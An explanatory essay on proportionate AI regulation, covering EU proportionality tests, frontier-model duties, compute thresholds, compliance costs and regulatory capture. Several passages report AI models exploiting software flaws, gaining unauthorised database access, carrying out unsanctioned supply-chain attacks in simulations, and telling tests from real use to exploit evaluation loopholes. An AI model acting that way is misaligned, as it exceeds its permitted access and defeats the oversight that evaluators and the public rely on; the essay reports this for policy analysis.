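# Proportionate AI regulation: strict duties for frontier models, lighter ones for small models and academic research

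## What proportionate regulation of AI means

Proportionate regulation of artificial intelligence means that a rule's burden matches the risk it reduces and is no greater than necessary. In practice it usually means strict duties for the few companies that build the most capable models, and lighter duties or none for small developers, universities and low-risk uses. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time, able to perform a wide range of tasks competently. Several US laws define them as models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. By August 2026 three US states and the European Union had statutes for the most capable models, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026).

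Proportionate regulation of AI has wide official support. The Bletchley Declaration, which the United States and other governments signed at a British summit on AI safety in 2023, called for a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach. That phrase leaves open what the regulatory burden should be proportionate to, and who, from laboratory to user, should bear it.

### How a model reaches its users

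To build a general-purpose model, developers and data workers first gather text, images and other material, much of it from the internet. They remove duplicates and harmful content and convert the rest into a form the model can learn from. During pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, while an algorithm adjusts its numerical parameters, or weights. This produces a base model with broad knowledge. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the base model further, on chosen examples or with rewards for good answers, to adapt it to a particular purpose.

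The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 estimate that fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training, though developers have since drawn more of their gains from the later stages of training.

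A developer can keep a model's weights private and sell access over the internet, or publish them. If the weights are published, the model is called open-weight, and anyone can download, run and modify it. The developer cannot recall it, and others can remove its safeguards more easily.

Most people use AI through a system, meaning one or more models joined to other software. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that adds a chat interface, web access and content processing to the GPT-5 model. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) limits the word "model" to the trained parameters and their architecture, and warns that an unclear boundary between models and systems leads to misallocated duties, duplicate compliance work and gaps in enforcement. Company documents already blur this boundary. Google DeepMind's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro, for instance, also describes safety filters that are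 part of the product rather than the model.

The company that trains a model is its developer, which the EU AI Act calls a "provider". A downstream developer modifies or builds on a model that someone else trained, as when a medical software firm fine-tunes an AI laboratory's model on X-ray images. A hospital that uses the firm's product without modifying it is a user. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) points out that a downstream developer may know too little about the underlying model to judge the risks of its own changes, while the original developer cannot foresee every change that others will make.

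Distillation means training a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", so that the student gains much of the teacher's ability. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models in this way with as few as 1,000 examples. Because distillation needs an existing teacher, it cannot directly advance the frontier, but it can spread advanced abilities to developers with little money, even when the teacher's weights are secret.

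### The three-step test in European law

Lawyers had defined proportionality long before anyone applied it to AI. Galetta (2021) traces the structured test to a 1958 judgment on pharmacies by the German Federal Constitutional Court. The EU's Court of Justice adopted a similar formula. Under its judgment in *The Queen/Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food, ex parte FEDESA and Others* (1990), a ban on an economic activity was lawful only if it was appropriate and necessary for a legitimate aim. Where several appropriate measures existed, the authorities had to choose the least onerous, and its disadvantages could not be disproportionate to the aim.

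*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock et al., 2026) restates this as three conditions. A measure is suitable if it is at least minimally effective in serving its aim. It is necessary if no less restrictive measure would work equally well. It is balanced if its burden does not clearly outweigh its benefit. ACA-Europe's glossary entry *Proportionality* makes the last condition stricter by requiring the benefit to exceed the harm. The difference matters when the evidence is poor, because a measure with roughly equal burden and benefit meets only the first version of the condition.

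The proportionality test binds authorities acting under EU law, but its questions can be asked of any rule. Suppose a law requires every developer of a general-purpose model to pay an outside laboratory $2 million to test before release whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

A suitable evaluation has to produce a result that is informative about the risk. Mougan and colleagues, several of whom work at the European Commission's AI Office, ask whether an evaluation is realistic, sensitive, specific to the risk and rigorous. A multiple-choice biology exam on which every recent model scores near the top would not be sensitive enough, because it could not register any further improvement. A test that requires the model to plan and troubleshoot laboratory work would be better.

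The invented law has more difficulty meeting the test of *necessity*. Mougan's team recommend cheap screening first and heavier tests only where the screen is inconclusive or indicates danger, because a model that plainly fails simplified tasks is unlikely to succeed at real ones. If a $20,000 screen rules out danger in most small models as reliably as the full test, a law that demands the full test from everyone goes further than necessary. Equal reliability is hard to establish, however, because two tests can measure different parts of a risk, no single metric captures both, and someone has to judge whether the remaining difference matters.

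*Balance.* For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, $2 million is 0.01% of a year's revenue. For a university group with a $10 million grant, it is a fifth of the budget. The company's model is also probably far more capable, so it could do more harm. The hypothetical law could therefore pass the balance test for the largest models but fail it for the smallest. A legislator who wanted to keep the law would make the duty lighter for smaller models.

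The three steps rarely single out one correct rule. Mougan and colleagues compare three ways of testing whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in software. HonestCyberEval is cheap and shows the model the relevant code, so failure is informative but success is only a weak sign of danger. BountyBench is closer to how security experts work, but evaluators have to set up and run several systems. CyberGym covers the largest and most varied set of flaws and appears to cost the most. Each test reaches levels of effectiveness that neither of the others can match at a lower burden, so all three pass the necessity step. Mougan and colleagues find that choosing among them in the balancing step requires a normative judgment from the regulator, though one with scientific grounds. EU law's precautionary principle is a further reason to continue testing until the estimate of risk is firm enough.

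### Risk, means and size

People call a rule proportionate in at least three senses. They may mean that duties rise with the risk a model poses, that duties fit the money, staff and expertise the regulated party can devote to compliance, or that duties rise with the party's size, usually its revenue or headcount. These senses are easy to conflate. For example, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote at the governor's request, defines proportionate obligations in a single sentence as both commensurate with risk and light enough that organisations have the resources to comply.

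Size is the easiest of the three to measure, and legislators have used it as a proxy both for a firm's means and for the risk it poses. The US Fair Labor Standards Act exempts businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue from record-keeping because record-keeping is a greater burden on small firms. US banking law subjects banks with $250 billion or more in assets to closer scrutiny because of the damage their failure could do.

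The table uses five hypothetical developers to help distinguish the senses of "proportionate". It gives their training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model, in FLOP (floating-point operations).

| Developer | Description | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Established laboratory with $20 billion in revenue | 5×10^26 | 5 times |
| B | Well-funded new laboratory with no revenue | 2×10^26 | 2 times |
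| C | Retailer with $50 billion in revenue | 10^24 | 1% |
| D | University consortium | 6×10^24 | 6% |
| E | Start-up that distils a frontier model | 5×10^24 | 5% |

The different senses of "proportionate" lead to different duties for developers B and C. B's training run is 200 times the size of C's, so if compute is even a rough guide to capability, B's model poses the greater risk. Duties matched to risk would therefore be strict for B and light for C. Matching duties to revenue would instead make them strict for C and leave B with none. Duties matched to means could be strict for both, since B's investors can pay for tests, just as C's customers can.

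Real companies show the same mismatch. The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* names the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small firm with an influential model, and notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may count as relatively small by conventional measures such as headcount. General measures of company size can also cover large firms from other industries that are only exploring AI. The report recommends choosing a measure that fits the rule's purpose, with headcount or revenue for sheltering start-ups and test results for preventing the misuse of dangerous capabilities.

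That advice gives risk priority in laws against catastrophic harm, because a developer's lack of money does not reduce the harm to the victims of an attack. A developer's resources still matter to how it meets a duty, and a rule that ignores them favours incumbents. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) raises this danger about badly scoped rules, which large providers can absorb more easily. Mougan and colleagues would weigh a burden against the provider's size and capacity, but would also ask how far the provider's constraints result from its own choices. On that view, a laboratory that spent its whole budget on chips would have a weak claim to relief from testing.

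### Rules on building and rules on use

Some AI laws govern how a company develops and releases a model. The EU AI Act, for example, requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk (its term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable models) to evaluate those models and protect them against cyberattack. Those duties apply whether customers use the model to write poems or to sort job applications. Other laws govern how people use AI. Colorado's statute on automated decision-making technology is one of a group of rules that, according to the Center for Data Innovation, apply to the use of a system and address matters such as discrimination and data misuse. Such rules can apply even to a very small model if an employer uses it to reject applicants.

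The case against regulating model development is that harm depends on how a model is used. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) argues that the applications of a general-purpose model have no common purpose. They share only technical properties, such as model size and compute, which don't correspond to any particular harm. Rules aimed at such models therefore tend to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". However, *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British policy, argues that rules on developing the most advanced models can make up for weaknesses in regulating their use, because developers are better placed than their customers to assess what a system can do.

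Which argument is stronger depends on the harm. Hiring discrimination happens inside an organisation that a regulator can inspect, and whether anyone is harmed depends on how the system is used. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon will ignore rules on proper use, so the developer may be the last law-abiding party able to prevent the harm. Frontier AI laws and bills in the United States address this second kind of harm, which they call catastrophic risk and typically define as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage.

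Rules for the creators of general-purpose models do not remove the need for rules for those who adapt them, or vice versa. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), which models regulation as a game between the creator of a general-purpose model and a specialist who adapts it, warns that duties on the creator alone risk giving specialists a "free pass" for harmful applications. Duties on application developers alone might miss the firms with the most influence over the technology. Williams and colleagues add that fine-tuning can undo the original developer's safeguards, though they also think that directly regulating so many varied downstream developers could stifle innovation.

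### Over-inclusion and under-inclusion

Any general rule will fit some cases badly. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, gives the example of a minimum driving age of sixteen. The rule is meant to keep irresponsible drivers off the road, but it bars some careful fifteen-year-olds (over-inclusion) and lets some reckless adults drive (under-inclusion). An AI law is over-inclusive if it covers models that pose little of the risk it targets, and under-inclusive if it misses models that pose that risk.

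In principle, a regulator could avoid both errors, covering harmless models and missing dangerous ones, by judging each model on its merits. Schauer calls this particularistic decision-making and contrasts it with following a rule even where it fits badly. Most legal systems mix the two to some degree. He also notes that one error is easier to correct than the other. When a restaurant with a "no dogs" rule admits a guide dog, it narrows the rule, and few people would object. An official who stretches the same rule to keep out bears and pigs seems to claim more power. By the same reasoning, a regulator may find it easier to exempt a harmless model above a legal threshold than to bring in a dangerous one below it, unless the statute grants that power in advance.

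A regulatory threshold can cover too many models or too few. The Center for Data Innovation calls over-inclusion a "compliance tax" on developers whose models pose nothing like a catastrophic risk, and says it dilutes a regime meant for exceptional cases. Under-inclusion leaves potentially dangerous systems outside rules written for them. Because risk mostly varies by degree, any threshold will misclassify some models.

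A threshold of 10^26 FLOP covers A and B but not C, D or E. That is probably right for the retailer (C) and the universities (D). The start-up (E) is harder to judge, because its student model may have kept much of what made its teacher dangerous, and this can't be seen from the compute figure. Lowering the threshold does not solve the problem. The universities used 6×10^24 operations and the start-up used 5×10^24, so any compute threshold low enough to cover E also covers D.

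## The case for placing the strictest duties on a few developers

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) made an early case for strict rules that cover few developers. They were concerned with foundation models (models trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks) that are capable enough that they might pose severe risks to public safety. Their examples of dangerous capabilities include helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, carrying out unprecedented cyberattacks and evading human control. They did not think any model of 2023 had reached that level, but they thought it prudent to assume that the next generation might.

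They argued that rules for particular sectors, such as policing or critical infrastructure, would miss part of this risk. Dangerous abilities can emerge unexpectedly during training or after release, because nobody can test a general-purpose model on every task it might perform. Safeguards on a released model can fail, since hostile users keep looking for ways around them. The abilities also spread through theft, imitation and the publication of weights. In February 2023 Meta announced a language model called LLaMA and let researchers apply for access to its weights. Within a week, users had posted the weights on several websites. In March, Stanford researchers spent less than $600 adapting LLaMA with outputs from an OpenAI model to try to recreate ChatGPT, although later research suggested that this method does not match the larger model's capabilities.

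Anderljung and colleagues wanted developers of frontier models to test for dangerous capabilities, bring in outside experts, base release decisions on the assessed risk and keep monitoring models after release. Governments would require registration and reports, and might give an authority the power to punish violations or issue licences. The paper reserves licensing for the highest-risk activities and concedes that it could have been excessive for the systems of 2023. It also suggests initially exempting all models trained with fewer than about 10^26 FLOP, to avoid overburdening "small and academic developers, whose models will likely contribute very little to ...".

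The argument rests on four premises, though the paper does not list them in this form:

1. The gravest risks from general-purpose AI appear first in the most capable models.
2. Few developers make these models.
3. Complying with a strict law has fixed costs, which weigh most on small firms.
4. Regulators can examine only a few models well.

If dangerous abilities appear first in the models of a few companies, a law can address them without covering everyone else. Fixed costs and scarce expertise are also reasons to prefer a narrow law, but they would not justify one by themselves, since a developer's lack of money does not make its model safer. The case therefore depends mainly on whether the most serious risks do appear in those few companies' models.

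### Whether dangerous capabilities appear first at the frontier

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models on cyber tasks such as finding weaknesses in code and developing malware. In late 2023, models completed apprentice-level tasks 9% of the time. By December 2025, they did so 50% of the time. In 2025 the institute also tested the first model that could complete tasks intended for experts with more than ten years of experience.

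Those results show fast progress, but finding out who gets there first requires comparing leading models with their followers. In 2026 the AI Security Institute compared open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. On cyber tasks, the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as frontier closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. In December 2025 the institute had used external data to put the gap in general performance at four to eight months.

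The premise therefore holds for cyber capabilities, but closed models lead open ones by only a few months. Suppose a closed model released in January is the first that can break into a common type of server. On the 2026 figures, an open model with similar ability could be available to download sometime between May and August. Strict duties on the first developer would give software companies those few months to fix the server's flaws, but would do little to contain the ability afterward. IISD, a sustainable-development institute, notes in its summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that misuse is harder to prevent and trace with open-weight models. Whether a law gains more than those few months depends partly on whether it also covers the developers close behind the leader.

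The evidence on biological weapons is less direct. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several companies released new models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. This does not show that the models would provide such help, but it does mean the companies could no longer dismiss the possibility, which Anderljung and colleagues had regarded as a problem for the future.

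Evidence of harmful behaviour outside tests has also grown. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of California's frontier law, reports that models have found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to external databases. In September 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which compromise software that others rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These results are evidence of what the model tends to do under test conditions, not of how often it would do so in ordinary use.

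The *International AI Safety Report 2026* deliberately concentrates on risks that arise at the frontier, and leaves out subjects such as bias, privacy and copyright that the 2025 edition covered. Its emphasis on frontier risks therefore cannot show that frontier models cause most of the harm from AI. The report also describes well-documented use of AI for scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery, and a convincing scam letter does not require the newest model. The claim that frontier models pose the most danger is easier to defend for the gravest risks than for harm in general.

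Anderljung and colleagues also limit their definition of frontier AI to general-purpose models. They cite an experiment in which researchers asked a narrow drug-discovery system for the most toxic molecules it could find, and it identified more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. They exclude such systems on the grounds that other laws should deal with people who deliberately build dangerous specialised tools. That division is reasonable if those other laws exist, but small models can still pose dangers that a law on frontier models would not cover.

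Researchers disagree about how predictable dangerous capabilities are. A model's average error on its training task falls fairly smoothly as developers add compute, yet some abilities, such as unscrambling words or doing modular arithmetic, have seemed to appear suddenly. Critics call these jumps a "mirage" created by how researchers score the tests, because a test that gives no credit for nearly correct answers will show a sudden rise even if the model has been improving steadily. Anderljung and colleagues reply that all-or-nothing measures are often the ones that matter, since an answer to a mathematics problem is either right or wrong, and that researchers rarely know in advance which smoother measure would have predicted the result.

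The dispute affects how many models a law needs to cover. If developers could forecast each dangerous ability from smaller models, regulators could apply strict duties only to models expected to have one. If they cannot, the safer course is to cover every model that advances the frontier and relax the duties when tests find no danger. Anderljung and colleagues take the second view, so their definition includes models that *could* have dangerous capabilities as well as those that do.

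### Whether safety belongs to the model or its use

In *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay in AI Snake Oil, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor challenge the focus on models. They argue that, with a few exceptions, it makes no sense to ask whether a model is safe without specifying who will use it and in what setting. On this view, efforts to find a compute threshold for dangerous models are misdirected. They say policymakers had converged on 10^26 "rather arbitrarily".

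Their simplest example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks the recipient into opening a harmful link. The text of the email may be only an urgent request about a work project. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which is not part of the model's input. A developer could prevent its model from writing phishing emails only by making it refuse to write any emails, which would also stop honest businesses from using it for email. Email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses are better placed to catch the attack.

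Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument about biological weapons. Information on creating pathogens is already online, they say, and the hard steps are obtaining materials, growing cells without killing them or infecting oneself, and spreading the agent. Most questions a terrorist would ask concern ordinary synthetic biology. A model that could never assist a terrorist would therefore have to refuse to help with any bioengineering, which would hinder legitimate researchers.

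*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) offers useful terms for this disagreement. Traditional safety engineers work "downstream", for example by assessing a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather. Safety work on frontier models is mostly "upstream", because it considers dangers that do not depend on one application, such as a model's ability to evade human control. Narayanan and Kapoor think defences against misuse belong mainly downstream.

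A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts that many safety measures belong in the product or the setting where people use it. But it argues that others make sense at the level of the model, and that general statements ruling out either level are unhelpful. The original essay also allows some exceptions, and supports training models to refuse requests for child sexual abuse material because that content is harmful whatever the user's intent.

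The objection is also weaker where the model takes harmful actions without being asked. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote mainly about misuse, and said that their argument applies less strongly to accidents and some other failures. In a phishing case, the model lacks information about the user's purpose. In the AI Security Institute's simulations of unsanctioned attacks, the problem was GPT-6 Astra's own behavior, and information about the user's purpose would not have solved it. The setting still matters, since an agent with no access to outside software cannot attack it, but the model's own tendencies become part of the risk.

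Even for misuse, the essay weakens the case for certifying models as safe more than it weakens the case for frontier laws. It recommends testing the most advanced models to learn what attackers will soon be able to do, so that defenders can prepare. This fits the premise that new dangers appear first at the frontier. The essay also observes that the developer of a closed model can monitor queries and identify misuse afterwards, which is much easier than building perfect judgment into the model. A frontier law can require this testing and monitoring without assuming that safety is a property of the model's weights.

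Narayanan and Kapoor would assign responsibility differently, requiring anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. A company that has never trained a model could then have duties because it runs someone else's for thousands of customers. Narayanan and Kapoor also want third parties to do more of the testing, since a developer that discovers its product can be used for hacking may be unable to prevent it and would have to admit that. For scams and disinformation, their case for spending on downstream defences remains strong.

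They also recommend judging a model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what people can already do with existing tools. An earlier study they took part in found that the marginal risk of open models was low for automated detection of software flaws. The method is sound, and Anderljung and colleagues recommend something similar. But the finding applied to the models and defences of its time, and the institute's later cyber results are a reason to measure again.

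### How few developers are at the frontier

A law aimed at a few developers works only if building a dangerous model remains difficult. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge this assumption, writing that if millions of people had the resources to build such a model, governments might have to put more effort into regulating use and protecting potential victims. In 2023, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would have cost about $100 million or more in computing alone, which was more than most firms and nearly all universities could afford.

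Twelve companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. These documents describe how a company plans to manage risks as its models improve. The count is only a rough guide to the number of frontier developers, because it may include companies some distance behind the leaders and misses any frontier developer that published nothing. But it suggests that a regulator would be dealing with a dozen or so companies rather than thousands.

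The number of developers under the strictest duties depends on how far behind the leading model the frontier extends. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier systems as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. That definition would include an open model that trails by four to seven months, which a law covering only the most capable model would miss. For a risk that spreads within months, the broader definition is more useful, even though it brings in more developers.

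Some of those developers may operate abroad, or move abroad to escape strict rules. Anderljung and colleagues suggest applying the rules to any model that people within a jurisdiction can use, wherever the company trained it. This gives companies that want access to a large market a reason to comply. It is less effective for open-weight models, because users can download the weights from a foreign website without buying anything from the developer.

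### Fixed compliance costs and small firms

Some compliance costs hardly change with the size of the company. A developer has to write a safety framework, set up a procedure for reporting incidents and pay for an audit whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. If *F* is this fixed yearly cost, *R* is the company's revenue or budget, and *v* is the share of *R* taken up by costs that grow with the business, the total burden as a share of *R* is:

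burden = *F*/*R* + *v*

The second term is the same for a small company and a large one. The first shrinks as the company grows.

Suppose that a law costs every developer $1.5 million a year: $300,000 to write and update a framework, $500,000 for compliance staff and $700,000 for an outside audit. A developer with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.0075% of it on compliance. A ten-person start-up might have a yearly budget of $3 million, including $2 million for salaries. Compliance would take half that budget, as much as the start-up pays seven or eight of its staff.

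The assumption of equal cost somewhat understates developer A's costs, because a large laboratory has more models, employees and data centres for an auditor to examine. But even if the law cost A twenty times what it cost the start-up, or $30 million a year, that would be only 0.15% of A's revenue.

A law that applied only to training runs above 10^26 operations would exempt the start-up, which could not pay for a run that large. A new laboratory that could just afford one would have spent about $100 million on computing at 2023 prices, and compliance costs of $1.5 million would be 1.5% of that. Anderljung and colleagues count this as an advantage of compute thresholds, because developers that can pay for so much computing tend to be able to pay for compliance too. The correlation weakens as computing gets cheaper. If the price of the same run fell to $10 million, the duties would cost 15%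 as much as the run.

These figures are hypothetical and show the direction of the effect, not its size under any actual law. Anderljung and colleagues do not estimate compliance costs. A law that requires a published safety plan and incident reports could cost far less than $1.5 million, while one that delays a release for months to await a licence could cost far more in lost sales. Fixed costs weigh most on small firms as a matter of arithmetic, but whether they are large enough to drive firms out of the market depends on the duties.

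Small firms might also gain from strict duties on large ones. A ten-person company can build a medical assistant on someone else's model with more confidence if the original developer has had to test it. Anderljung and colleagues tentatively expect this effect to help innovation, and note that uncertainty about future rules and a public backlash after an accident would also do harm. They are less confident about research, because badly designed rules could burden work on reliability and safety and so worsen the problem the rules address.

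As an alternative to exemptions, the paper proposes subsidies and other support to limit compliance costs for smaller organisations. This would suit a small developer whose model is dangerous enough to need testing, because it would help the developer pay for the tests while still requiring them. The public would have to pay for this support, whereas an exemption costs nothing unless the exempt model causes harm.

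### What regulators can examine well

*Frontier AI Auditing* describes how much work a thorough examination involves. Auditors would need access to the model's internals, the training process, staff, and records of governance and computing power allocation. They would examine the whole organisation, because weak security or poor decisions can cause harm even if the company never releases the model. They would also have to continue after the first report, because changes to the model or the software around it could make their conclusions misleading within days or weeks.

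Brundage and colleagues propose closer scrutiny for the most advanced developers than for other frontier AI companies. They distinguish four levels of assurance and recommend the lowest, which matches the best current practice, as a starting point for frontier AI generally. For the companies closest to the state of the art, they set a near-term goal of the second level, at which auditors see more confidential information and rely less on the company's own statements. The two highest levels are not yet feasible.

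Few organisations have the staff to evaluate frontier systems. In 2024 the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* announced that the institute's technical team had grown to more than 30 researchers. BABL AI's *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards* (2025) says the institute evaluated more than 30 frontier systems between late 2023 and December 2025, which works out at around 15 a year.

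The more models a law covers, the less time a regulator with a fixed staff can spend on each. A regulator with 30 evaluators could complete 39 examinations a year if examining one model properly took five of them eight weeks. If the law covered 400 new models a year, the regulator could examine fewer than one in ten at that depth, or give every model about four person-weeks instead of forty. Four person-weeks might be enough to run standard tests, but would leave little time to look for abilities that those tests miss.

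Testing is also getting harder. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release. Evaluators also have to protect their systems from the models they test. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute described recent changes to the security of its frontier evaluations and the work that remained.

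Private auditors paid by developers could relieve the shortage, and Brundage and colleagues want the number of auditors to grow quickly. But they warn that audits will become a "checkbox exercise" if quality falls as the number grows. For the next few years, the shortage of expertise is therefore a good reason to reserve deep examinations for a few developers, but a much weaker reason to exempt everyone else from duties that need little expert attention, such as registering a model or reporting a serious incident. Regulators can use such reports to decide where their experts should look next.

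### The charge of regulatory capture

Companies that can easily afford to comply with a strict law have a commercial reason to support it if their rivals cannot. Critics of frontier regulation therefore suspect regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to serve its own interests. The early history of frontier regulation proposals gives them some grounds for this. *Frontier AI Regulation* listed people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft among its authors, alongside academics and policy researchers, although the paper notes that not every author endorsed every claim. OpenAI published the paper on its website in 2023. According to Pistillo and colleagues, in May 2023 OpenAI proposed a threshold based on capability or resources such as compute, and Microsoft suggested that a compute threshold might be the best option available.

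An opinion article from AlgoSoc (2023) made a related criticism, that AI policy discussion after the British safety summit looked increasingly like "safety washing", and argued that the frontier-model agenda rested on faulty assumptions. Even if a law did not affect its competitors' costs, a company could benefit from it by appearing responsible and drawing attention away from harms its products already cause.

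The usual reply to the objection about costs is that frontier laws exempt the smaller rivals they are said to hurt. The ten-person start-up in the example pays nothing under a 10^26 threshold, while developer A pays the full cost. A company that wanted to crush start-ups would do better to support a law that applied the same duties to everyone. Pistillo and colleagues say one merit of compute thresholds is that they can single out potentially dangerous systems without burdening small companies, universities and individual researchers.

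Critics reply that successful rivals do not stay small. The competitors that matter most to developer A are companies such as developer B, which must comply before it has any revenue because it has already completed a training run of 2×10^26 FLOP. An ambitious start-up can foresee the same compliance costs and may limit its growth to avoid them. An exemption for small firms therefore protects newcomers in their early years but leaves a barrier when they begin to challenge the incumbents.

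The height of that barrier depends on the law. At 2023 prices, B's run would have cost about $200 million in computing, so duties costing $1.5 million a year would add less than 1% to that. Investors who can finance the run are unlikely to withdraw over that amount. A licence could be a much greater obstacle, because a newcomer might wait for one while established companies kept selling models that were already licensed. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that licensing could concentrate power in the companies that hold licences. The rejoinder is therefore much more persuasive against licensing than against duties to publish a safety plan and report incidents.

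Frontier companies can also capture regulation by shaping the content of the rules, and exempting small firms does not prevent this. Regulators depend on these companies for technical knowledge, and rules written with their advice may favor them. For instance, a company might persuade a regulator to adopt its internal tests as the legal standard, so that it already complies while a rival has to rebuild its procedures. *Trust but Verify* says that California's law lets frontier companies design their own risk management, because they hold much of the relevant expertise, and gives government bodies the power to check their claims. If the government lacks staff who can check those claims, the companies will in effect supervise themselves.

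Anderljung and colleagues recommend involving many interest groups in writing rules, using independent experts, rotating officials between roles and requiring a waiting period before former regulators can work for the companies they regulated. They also want governments to be able to act against abuses of market dominance. Brundage and colleagues propose similar safeguards for private auditors, including disclosure of financial ties and terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. But few people understand frontier models well enough to examine them, and a long waiting period may discourage some of those people from joining a regulator or an audit firm.

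## How training-compute thresholds are counted and set

A law that reserves its strictest duties for a few developers needs a way to identify them, preferably before they release a dangerous model. Laws usually do this with a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. A developer's total depends on which operations it counts and how it estimates them, so two developers with nearly identical models can fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

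### Why compute became the usual proxy

Language models improve in a regular way as developers spend more compute on training them. Researchers call these regularities scaling laws. They measure improvement by a model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. A simple scaling law has the form:

L = E + a × C^(−b)

L is the loss, C is training compute, and E is the part of the loss that no amount of compute would remove. Researchers fit the constants a and b to the results of past training runs. If b were 0.05, each tenfold increase in compute would cut the removable part of the loss by about 11%. Tenfold differences in compute therefore matter more than differences of a few percent.

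*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, concludes that training compute correlates weakly with average performance across many tasks and does not reliably predict performance on any one of them. A compute threshold is therefore better at identifying generally capable models than models with one dangerous skill, such as designing a pathogen.

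Heim and Koessler (2024), in an earlier paper also called *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that compute is still the most suitable measure for deciding which models deserve a closer look. Developers can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test. It is easy to calculate, and outsiders such as cloud companies could check it without seeing how the model works. A developer that cuts its compute to avoid the law will generally end up with a weaker model, which limits the gain from evasion. Using more compute also costs more, so a high threshold spares developers with little money.

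Regulators could set the threshold in money instead. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million, but they see two drawbacks. Computing gets cheaper by a factor of about 1.35 a year, so a fixed sum would buy more operations each year. Developers also have no agreed way to decide whether a model's cost includes salaries and failed experiments.

The case for using compute is weakest on improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that these can raise a model's abilities as much as a fivefold to twentyfold increase in training compute would. At the lower figure, a model trained with 2×10^25 FLOP could perform like one trained with 10^26.

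### Compute as a filter

Heim and Koessler propose that a developer whose model crosses the compute threshold should first notify the regulator, test the model and assess its risks. The results would then determine which safeguards the developer must adopt. Heim and Koessler do not think compute should determine the safeguards, because it is only a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk. A regulator could require some precautions from the start, but should be able to lift them if they turn out to be unnecessary. Pistillo and colleagues also describe the threshold as a trigger for closer scrutiny, such as reporting and evaluations.

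Suppose developers A and B both train models using more than a threshold of 10^26 operations, and tests show that A's model can break into banking software while B's cannot. Both developers must notify the regulator and pay for the tests, but only A must adopt the strongest protections against theft and misuse.

Testing the models above the threshold corrects over-inclusion but misses dangerous models below it, which nobody has to test. Article 51 of the AI Act addresses this by letting the European Commission classify a model as posing systemic risk, whatever its training compute, if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Schauer's argument about rules is a reason to grant such a power in advance.

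A provider whose model crosses the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP must reduce risks and secure the model as well as test it. The provider can argue that its model is not among the most advanced and so poses no systemic risk. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), however, the provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The provider also cannot rely on safeguards it has added or plans to add. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

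### Counting by parameters and tokens

During training, a model processes each token in two passes. In the forward pass it makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter (one multiplication and one addition). In the backward pass the training algorithm works out how to adjust the parameters, which takes about four more. For a model with N parameters and D training tokens, the total is therefore:

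C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7×10^9) × (2×10^12) = 8.4×10^22 FLOP. The table compares this model and two larger ones with the thresholds in use.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4×10^22 | Just below 10^23 |
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3×10^24 | 63% of 10^25 |
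| 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8×10^25 | 3.8 times 10^25, but 38% of 10^26 |

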